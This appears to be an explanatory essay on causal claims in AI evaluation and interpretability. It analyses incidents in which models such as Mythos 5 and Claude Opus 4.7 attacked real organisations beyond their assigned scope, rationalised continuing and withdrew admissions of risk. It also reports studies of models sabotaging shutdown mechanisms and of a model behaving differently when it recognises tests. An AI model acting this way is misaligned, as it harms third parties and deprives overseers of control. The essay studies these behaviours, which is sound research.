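The added evidence can serve as an instrument because it changed how often the model said the target might be real. If the evidence affected the model's actions only through this recognition, the effect of the recognition is the change in actions divided by the change in statements, or about 0/0.77. Even if the real rate of out-of-bounds actions had fallen by 10 points and the experiment had missed it, the estimated effect would be only 13 points. Saying that the target might be real therefore had little or no influence on whether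 the model went ahead at this point in the run.

The model may still have acted on a belief that its target was probably not real, because "may be real" is a weak statement. When the researchers asked at the end of these replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the share of answers saying they might rose only from 10% to 17%, with wide margins of error. In another test, they asked Mythos 5 at action 81 how likely its target was to be real. It answered 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when they asked why it was going ahead. The signs of a real system may have led the model to mention a possibility it still considered remote.

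Its behaviour may also have had a threshold. Suppose a model stops only if it thinks the target is more likely real than not. Evidence that raises its estimate from 2% to 30% will change what it writes but not what it does, while evidence that raises it to 99% will change both. The researchers tested something close to the 99% case by adding a line to the tool output stating that the host was on the public internet and not a replica. The rate of the original action fell to 0%, though in 22% of these replays the model looked for a simulated place to publish the package instead.

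Whether the target seemed real therefore had some effect on what Mythos 5 did. But if it stopped only when the evidence of a real target was overwhelming, the false belief is only part of the explanation. Mythos 5 acted both because it gave a low estimate of the chance that the target was real and because it was willing to continue unless that chance was very high. A large enough change in either the estimate or the willingness would have prevented the action.

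The added line may also have worked as an instruction. Servers don't normally announce that they are not replicas, so the model could have taken the line as a warning from whoever was running the test. The 22% is some evidence against this, because a model that took the line only as an order to stop would have had less reason to look for a simulated alternative. Researchers could test this directly by separately varying whether the host is real and whether the model has permission to use it. If the model stopped at a simulated host that was off limits but continued at a real one when nobody had mentioned permission, it would be responding to the prohibition.

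### Reminders that wear off

In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a user message reminding Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. Without the reminder, none of the replays stopped. The reminder's effect depended on how many turns separated it from the point where the model continued.

| Turns since the reminder | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays that stopped | 90% | 55% | 45% | 40% |

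The reminder gave no information about whether the target was real, but it usually stopped the model when it came last. A large effect from an edit therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had been mistaken about its surroundings.

Anthropic suggests that the model kept going partly because it was already doing so, and that this also affected how it interpreted new evidence. The fading effect fits this explanation. But the model may have taken the turns after the earlier reminders as a sign that the reminder didn't apply. Those turns came from the original run, in which the model had seen no reminder and carried on. A reminder normally stops the model 90% of the time, so a reminder followed by three more turns of the same activity would rarely occur naturally.

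### The same evidence, alone and in context

Anthropic also showed each tool output from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1.1% of its actions, described it as simulated for 72%, and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

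The original model treated the evidence as real in about 1.5% of the actions where it took a position, so the fact that it wasn't asked the question doesn't explain the gap.

The gap doesn't by itself show bias, because the original model's prompt said it had no internet access and the copies were not told this. Anthropic's July report noted that security exercises often include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real. Anyone who trusted the prompt would have had some reason to treat a genuine web page as part of the exercise. A fairer comparison would give the copies the original prompt but not the model's earlier actions. If they still judged most of the outputs to be real, the prompt could not explain the gap.

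Other evidence suggests that the prompt was not the only influence. The researchers interrupted the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might reached about 88% shortly after the model committed to publishing the package. It had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. During this decline, the prompt stayed the same and the evidence that the internet was real grew.

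The share then jumped to about 40% when the system summarized the model's history a second time. A summary adds no evidence about the outside world, so the model's earlier answers must have depended partly on the details or wording of its history.

These answers are weak evidence of the belief the model acted on. The peak of 88% came soon after action 67, yet when asked a similar question around that stage in the unedited replays, the model gave an acknowledgement only 10% of the time. Anthropic warns that rephrasing such questions changes the answers. For example, describing the answer as a private note that the operators would not read raised the share from 13% to 27%.

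The model's behaviour after admitting a risk is more informative. When it conceded that it might be causing real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

### A model that stopped once

The second model was an unreleased research model of about the same ability. Its target shut down partway through the exercise, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. After a long time testing whether the internet was real, the model concluded that it was a replica. It then broke into another organisation's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic judged this better than the behaviour of the older Opus 4.7, which had continued after recognising that its target was real.

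For the September assessment, the researchers replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped. They counted how often it stopped the attack or backed away from it within ten turns.

| Change to the transcript | Replays that de-escalated |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's details made to look fictitious | 0% |
| Neutral statement added to the model's reasoning | 14% |
| Statement that the setting is simulated added to its reasoning | 0% |
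| Statement that the setting is real added to its reasoning | 100% |

The favourable contrast in July therefore rested on an unusual outcome. But the 5.5% applies only to the next ten turns. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten turns, it would stop within 100 turns about 43% of the time. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and a model that has decided to continue may keep doing so.

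A rate this low also makes the effect of fictitious details hard to measure. Even if the true rate stayed at 5.5%, a set of 53 replays would have about a 5% chance of containing no de-escalation.

The added statements had much larger effects. Adding a statement that the setting was real raised de-escalation by 86 points compared with adding the neutral statement. A false belief seems to have been a cause of this model's attack, since the model always de-escalated once its reasoning contained the correct belief.

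However, the researchers had written the conclusion that the setting was real into the model's reasoning, whereas they gave Mythos 5 a line of tool output that it still had to interpret. The 100% figure measures what the model does once its reasoning contains that conclusion, not how often real evidence would lead it there. When the researchers replayed the period in which the model had tested the internet, it wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that it was in a simulation.

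The false belief may have had a cause that would also have led to the attack in other ways. In every replay where the researchers gave the model a command for ending, without penalty, a task that had become impossible, it used the command within four turns of finding its target down. It would therefore never have reached the other organisation, whatever it believed about the internet. So the lack of a way to end the task was also a cause of the attack.

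Being unable to finish or abandon a task might cause a model both to keep attacking and to describe its surroundings as simulated, even if the description has no effect on the attack. The pressure to finish would then be a confounder. A fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, also began with an impossible task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and the model then entered an outside system.

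### Mistaken about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. When the researchers interrupted the run and asked, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. The model did not mistake its target for a simulation, so if a false belief caused the attack, it was a belief about permission.

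The researchers added different texts to the transcript to test this.

| Text added | Any action against the company's system | Actions that went beyond reading data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| Record showing that the business was several years old | 67% | 17% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| User message forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The business record had little effect, but the model usually said the company was real even without it, so the record had little to change. The two texts about permission had large effects, and Anthropic concludes that the model's actions seemed to depend on a belief that they were authorised. But both texts also included an instruction to keep out, which may explain some of their effect. A record showing that the organisers had never contacted the company would correct the belief without forbidding anything.

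It is also doubtful that the model had a settled belief about permission. In only 1.5% of replays was there any sign of it questioning who owned the system or whether it had authorisation. When the researchers later asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. It may have assumed permission without thinking about it, in which case asking about permission could create the belief that the question was supposed to measure.

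### Other evidence about what the models believed

Activations might reveal a belief that a model doesn't state. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the descriptions suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can make things up. It would help to know how often the tool produces such descriptions when the environment really is simulated. As with a probe, even a reliable description wouldn't show that the information in it affected the attack.

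Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident from July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so a mistakenly open connection can't explain this case. In a passage from its first technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI called it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. That was more cautious than Anthropic's July statement about its own incidents.

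AISI then rebuilt its test as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

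This is stronger evidence against the false-belief explanation than any statement made during an attack, because the model could give the right answer and often attacked anyway. But it doesn't show that the model had the answer in mind when it attacked, because the question may have prompted it to consider something it would otherwise have ignored. Having the model answer the question before continuing would show whether it still attacks after considering the harm. In Anthropic's experiment, Mythos 5 rarely stopped after conceding a risk, but it usually described that risk as small.

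METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review for METR, relies solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it doesn't independently test why the incidents happened.

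### Resisting shutdown to finish a task

A similar dispute concerns models that interfere with their own shutdown. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, tested 13 models for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI. In more than 100,000 trials, the models worked on a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several sometimes sabotaged the mechanism to finish the task, and some did so in up to 97% of trials despite explicit instructions not to interfere.

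Such results could suggest that models value their own survival, or that they misunderstood what the user wanted. Schlatter and colleagues found that the models' behaviour depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers usually put general instructions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the second explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an environment modelled on an earlier version of Palisade's. Gemini had to request mathematics problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut down its machine. The researchers counted Gemini as compliant only if it made that request immediately. They ran each version 1,000 times.

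| Version | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after Gemini has submitted its answers | 100% |

Gemini complied in 7% of runs. The other 93% include both runs where it sabotaged the shutdown and many where it tried to submit its answers early or save its work, which also counted as a failure to comply.

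With the two versions that gave shutdown priority, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini never tried to avoid it in 500 runs each, so the true rate in each of those tests is probably below 0.6%. The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that Gemini was trying to complete what it took to be its main task, and that unclear instructions explained its resistance. They did not rule out a preference for survival but thought this environment provided little evidence of one.

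Part of the improvement from 84% to 100% may have come simply from telling Gemini how to pass. The clearer instructions also told it to keep requesting problems, which was the action that counted as compliance, because it had sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept shutdown.

Gemini's reasoning also suggests that it was confused. In 89% of the runs where it was instructed to allow shutdown but did not comply, its reasoning included speculation about whether the warning was part of the puzzle. Linking this confusion to resistance would require knowing how often the same speculation appeared in runs where Gemini complied.

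### Does the cure reveal the cause?

Critics object that stopping a behaviour with a prompt doesn't show what caused it. Gemini may have reasoned that it couldn't finish the problems if its machine shut down, and so had a reason to prevent the shutdown. A stronger instruction could outweigh that reason without removing it. On this view, the experiment shows only that current models give explicit instructions more weight than such reasons.

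The critics also argue that this resistance does not require a separate survival drive. Almost any goal is harder for a system to achieve after it is shut down, so a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal. Theorists call this *instrumental convergence*. If that reasoning produced the resistance, developers might have to write a new instruction for every harmful shortcut a model could find.

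The Google DeepMind side replies that the experiment was meant to find what drives behaviour in this environment, and that following instructions and trying to finish the assigned task are enough to explain the results. They accept that the same wording may fail elsewhere, but they see an important difference between a model that resists shutdown to finish a task it has just been given and one that has a lasting goal of its own. The first kind is much easier to control if developers can reliably tell it which instruction comes first.

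Both sides can explain why clearer instructions work, so that result doesn't favour either. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task is more informative, because it removes the conflict without adding an instruction. A strong desire to survive should have caused some resistance even then, and there was none. But the critics' explanation also predicts full compliance once the work is finished. The warning about being wiped and replaced is less informative, because the researchers tested it only alongside the instruction that gave shutdown priority. An effect would have been more likely to show if they had added the warning to the version in which Gemini complied 84% of the time.

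Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping the instructions the same and varying how much unfinished work the shutdown would destroy. If resistance comes from reasoning about the task, it should increase with the amount of work at stake. But it might also increase if the model is unsure of its instructions, because the model could take a greater loss as a sign that the user wanted the work saved. Researchers would therefore also need to ask the model, in separate runs, what the user wants. If it says the user wants it to allow the shutdown, but it still resists in runs where it isn't asked, unclear instructions are a poor explanation.

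## What must a study report before it calls an error the cause?

The dispute over Gemini's resistance to shutdown shows why readers need to know which explanations an experiment could tell apart. Interpretability papers seldom report this, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026).

### Validation and identification

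Lin and Liu object that papers often treat a good value on a validation metric, such as how much a patch changes the output, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. If a patch repairs a third of the invented model's errors, misreading is the cause of those errors only if the patch changed nothing but the reading, and the repair rate is no evidence that this condition holds.

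| Method | What papers usually report | What this leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output | Whether the effect took a route the model normally uses |
| Raising a sparse autoencoder feature | Change in behaviour | Whether the feature is a real unit of the model or one of many ways to divide up its activations |
| Distributed alignment search | Interchange intervention accuracy | Whether the search found a structure the model uses or trained its way to a match |
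| Removing what a probe found | Change in the output, or none | Whether the same information is also stored elsewhere |

Lin and Liu want papers to follow five rules:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the result changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
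5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

Their main example is a 2023 study of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with one of two names. Under these rules, the study would have had to state that its patches did not activate dormant pathways. Reviewers could then have asked for a test of that claim before Makelov and colleagues showed how such patches can mislead.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to see how common the problem is. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation metric as causal support, three did so in part, and the other two were critiques of the methods themselves. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section. They counted 19 or 26 papers that treated a validation metric as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements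 between the coders.

The second audit is limited because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely reveals whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The coders agreed 57% of the time on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would also lower agreement. A single person coded the first audit, and Lin and Liu chose its papers deliberately, so it can't show how common the practice is in the field. Their case for the rules doesn't depend on these counts, since nobody can check an assumption that a paper leaves out.

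### Explanations that fit equally well

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the estimand, the interventions the claim covers and the *equivalence class*, which is the set of explanations that fit the evidence equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off B, A alone reproduces every output, and B does the same when A is off. So "A produces the output", "B produces the output" and "both produce the output" all fit perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation would rule out "both", which is the true one, and leave a tie between the other two.

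A different intervention shows which explanation is right. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, which "B does it" can't explain. Setting B to 1 rules out "A does it" in the same way. Until someone runs both tests, the researcher should report all three explanations.

Likewise, a study that only rewords the invented model's negated questions can't show whether the model misreads them or is worse at recalling what animals lack than what they have, so it should report both as possible causes.

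### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers prefer to judge a method by its results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress toward the final goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it learned little from improving their reconstruction error, because nobody knew how small the error had to be. It learned more from testing its prediction that probes built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which they mostly did not.

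The team's example of good practice is an Anthropic study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The method was useful even without a full account of how the model works. But treating the 8% as the model's real tendency assumes that the edit increased misbehaviour only by reducing the model's recognition of tests.

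Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task carries over to the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the task but fail on the goal. The right standard depends on how the result will be used. If a reminder to watch for "not" raises the invented model's accuracy, its developer can use the reminder without knowing why it works. But a developer who plans months of training on negated sentences is relying on the explanation and needs evidence for it.

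*Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence in research on behaviour such as deception: evidence of what a model does, of what harm follows and of why the model does it. Evidence of what a model does can be enough to justify monitoring it, but a claim about intent needs evidence of why the model does it.

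### When 3,000 answers count as 300

Suppose the researcher has the invented model answer each of the 300 negated questions ten times, and half of the 3,000 answers are right. The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, seems to be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 3000}$, or 0.9 percentage points, but this calculation treats the ten answers to each question as if they came from ten different questions.

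The formula in Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of chance. If $x$ is the model's probability of answering a given question correctly, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single answer to it, $n$ the number of questions and $K$ the number of answers to each, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]/K}{n}}$$

Suppose the model has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 10% chance on the rest. Then $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 0.16$ and $E[\sigma^2] = 0.09$, so the standard error is

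$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 + 0.09/10}{300}} \approx 0.024$$

That is 2.4 points, more than two and a half times the naive figure. It would have been 2.9 points with one answer per question and would still be 2.3 with a million answers per question, so after the first few repeats, only adding questions would lower it much.

The questions may also come in groups. If the 300 questions consist of 60 sets of five about the same animals, and results within a set have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for one answer per question rises from 2.9 to 5 points. Miller measured this effect on real tests, including DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 1.34 points when he allowed for the grouping and 0.44 when he didn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard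 errors 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true values about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the reported ones.

One remedy is to *bootstrap* whole groups, that is, redraw them at random many times and measure how much the result varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this for repeated answers and for questions about a shared passage.

The right unit of observation depends on the claim. If Anthropic wants to know how often Mythos 5 would have stopped at action 67 of a particular run, each replay from that point is a separate observation. For a claim about how the model behaves in security tests generally, all those replays count as one run. Likewise, Bogdan and colleagues resampled many thousands of continuations, but from only ten mathematics questions.

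### Comparing each question with itself

The researcher also has the plain version of every negated question. Suppose that switching to plain wording turns 75 wrong answers into right ones and 15 right answers into wrong ones, a net gain of 60 questions, or 20 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.3}{300}} \approx 0.039$$

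A paired analysis uses the change on each question, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average squared change is 90/300, so the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 - 0.20^2}{300}} \approx 0.029$$

Pairing the questions narrows the 95% interval for the effect from 12–28 points to 14–26, because a question about an obscure animal tends to be hard in both wordings and that shared difficulty cancels out. Without pairing, the researcher would need about 530 questions in each wording to get an interval this narrow.

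Averaging several answers to each problem reduces the standard error of a paired comparison. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points for a paired comparison without averaging and 1 to 2 points with it.

### Searching many places

A researcher who patches each of 32 layers at 12 word positions runs 384 tests. Even if none of these locations matters, about 19 will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. To show the danger, neuroscientists in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using the standard analysis without correcting for the number of places tested, they found regions that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues repeated the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights and found statistically significant correlations between its activations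 and the sentiment of film reviews.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/384, or 0.00013. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) with 0.05/384, the next with 0.05/383 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. For all three methods, the researcher has to count every test, including unreported ones. *evalci* applies its corrections to all the comparisons it runs.

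### Random networks and random directions

A correction for many tests doesn't help when an effect is real but uninteresting. Méloux and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with $B$ randomised copies. If $T$ is the score of the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Researchers compared sentiment probes on a trained BERT model with probes on 100 random copies of it. The probes on the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from the probes on the random copies at any layer. Film reviews contain words like "awful", and some of that information survives even random processing. The researchers also probed a small language model for the coordinates of places. The raw word embeddings accounted for about 45% of the variance,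 and the trained layers improved on this only slightly.

Méloux and colleagues note that 20 random copies are enough for a p-value below 0.05, which is true of a single test. Testing 384 locations lowers the threshold to 0.00013, and the researcher would need at least 7,679 copies to pass it. Comparing the trained network's best score with the best score anywhere in each random copy needs fewer copies, because it makes the search a single test.

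Random networks can be used to check whether training created the information a probe finds. They are less useful for testing whether an error caused a wrong answer, because a random network has no real ability that the error could impair. A random change of the same size, or an activation from an unrelated question, is a better baseline for that claim.

Training a model on narrow harmful material can make it misbehave more widely. But when Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, a judge still counted 5.9% of its coherent responses as misaligned. A study that blames harmful content for misalignment therefore has to find a rate clearly above the one produced by content that is unusual but harmless.

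### Fixing the rule before seeing the data

Researchers also make many choices that don't look like tests. Gupta and colleagues obtained misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9% on the same responses by changing only the judge model and whether borderline scores counted. A researcher who chooses these settings after seeing the results can get almost any rate in that range.

In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fixed their rules and reported failures as well as successes. They studied rewordings that should not change the answer to a multiple-choice question but sometimes make Qwen3-32B get it wrong. They copied one component's output from the run with the original wording into the run with the new wording, and vice versa.

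The first rule chose the component with the largest average effect over all rewordings. On held-out questions, its effect was indistinguishable from zero for all three kinds of rewording. Only three of the 244 rewordings had caused a wrong answer, and the patch repaired none of them. This is weak evidence that the patch fails, because a method that repairs 60% of errors would miss all three about 6% of the time.

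Hu and colleagues looked back at their earlier data and saw that the patch helped where the rewording had hurt the model and hurt where the rewording had helped. They wrote a new rule that covered only the failures and fixed it before collecting rewordings of 250 new questions. The patch repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes of the same size repaired none. The average effect over all rewordings was still indistinguishable from zero.

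The second result is credible because the rule came before the data, but it answers a narrower question than the first. It is also imprecise. If the 27 failures were independent, the true repair rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 66%, but the failures came from only 21 questions. Hu and colleagues had set a minimum of 20 failed questions for each kind of rewording, and no kind reached it.

Random changes are also an easy baseline to beat. The patched component is in the 54th of 64 layers, at the last word of the prompt, where its output may contain the answer. To test this, Hu and colleagues reordered the options and compared the original patch with patches from other questions with the same correct letter. The original patch repaired 16 of 37 failures, the same-letter patches 10 of 148, and random changes none of 148. The letter alone therefore explains little of the benefit, though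 the patch may carry the answer in some other form. Of the 32 rewordings that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one of the four option orders, so in those cases the rewording was only part of the cause.

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues studied hints that the model's chain of thought didn't mention. On logic problems, adding part of the hint's effect on the activations made the hinted answer slightly more likely. For mathematics and health questions, they set a criterion in advance that the average effect must be positive. The average was −0.0022 in log-probability, with a 95% interval from −0.0121 to 0.0099, so the criterion failed. Afterwards they found that they could predict the effect's direction for 73 of 82 questions, and labelled this result *post hoc*, meaning chosen after seeing the data. Always predicting a negative effect would have been right for 55. The predictions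 also came from the slope of the model's response at the same activations, which should predict the effect of a small enough change.

A study that claims an effect is negligible should also say beforehand how large a difference would matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that limit. Training on negated sentences raised the invented model's accuracy on ordinary questions by 1 point more than unrelated training did. If the limit were, perhaps, 2 points, the interval around that difference would have to lie between −2 and 2. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses bounds of this kind, and also runs its method on two samples from the same model, where any difference it detects is a false alarm.

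### Other questions and other models

An effect measured on one set of questions may be larger or smaller on another. If the effect depends on some feature $z$ of the question, and the effect at each value of $z$ is the same in both sets, the researcher can calculate the new average:

$$\text{effect}_{\text{new}} = \sum_z P_{\text{new}}(z) \times \text{effect}(z)$$

Suppose negation lowers the invented model's accuracy by 10 points on short questions and 40 on long ones. A third of the 300 negated questions are long, so the average drop is 20 points. On the second test, the model got 40% of the negated questions right. If two thirds of those questions are long, the predicted drop is 30 points. The model should then get 70% of the plain versions right, which the researcher can check by running them.

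Without such a check, findings often fail to transfer. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text. Hu and colleagues built a score that predicts which rewordings will cause errors, using the model's initial preference for the right answer and two measures of how the rewording changes its activations. On the questions they developed it with, the score had an AUROC of 0.953, against 0.869 for the initial preference alone. On a different test, without refitting, the score's AUROC fell to 0.926, while the initial preference alone reached 0.956. The score also predicted that 10% of rewordings would cause errors, when only 2.5% did.

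A location found in one model's network may not transfer to another model either. The most informative layers were layers 52 to 54 of 64 in Qwen and 38 to 45 of 60 in Google's Gemma 4.

### A checklist for the claim about negation

A version of the researcher's original claim that readers could check would include the following.

| What to report | Entry for the invented model |
|---|---|
| Claim | Causal, about the score on this test |
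| Estimand | Points the score would gain if the model read every negation correctly |
| Interventions | Plain rewording and a correct restatement in the chain of thought, with separate results |
| Main assumptions | The plain wording gives no hints; misread questions are no harder than the others; the judge labels misreadings correctly |
| If an assumption fails | The estimated gain is 6 points, but only 3 if obscure facts explain half of the link between misreading and wrong answers |
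| Explanations still open | Worse recall of what animals lack; a restatement that makes the model more careful in general |
| Unit and uncertainty | 300 pairs of questions; the negated wording costs 20 points on them, with a 95% interval of 14 to 26 |
| Search | Every prompt, layer and position tried, with a correction for their number |
| Baselines | A restatement that changes the wording but not the meaning; random activation changes of the same size |
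| Fixed in advance | The definition of a negated question, the judge's instructions and the smallest effect that matters |
| Scope | One model and one test, with a prediction for the second test |
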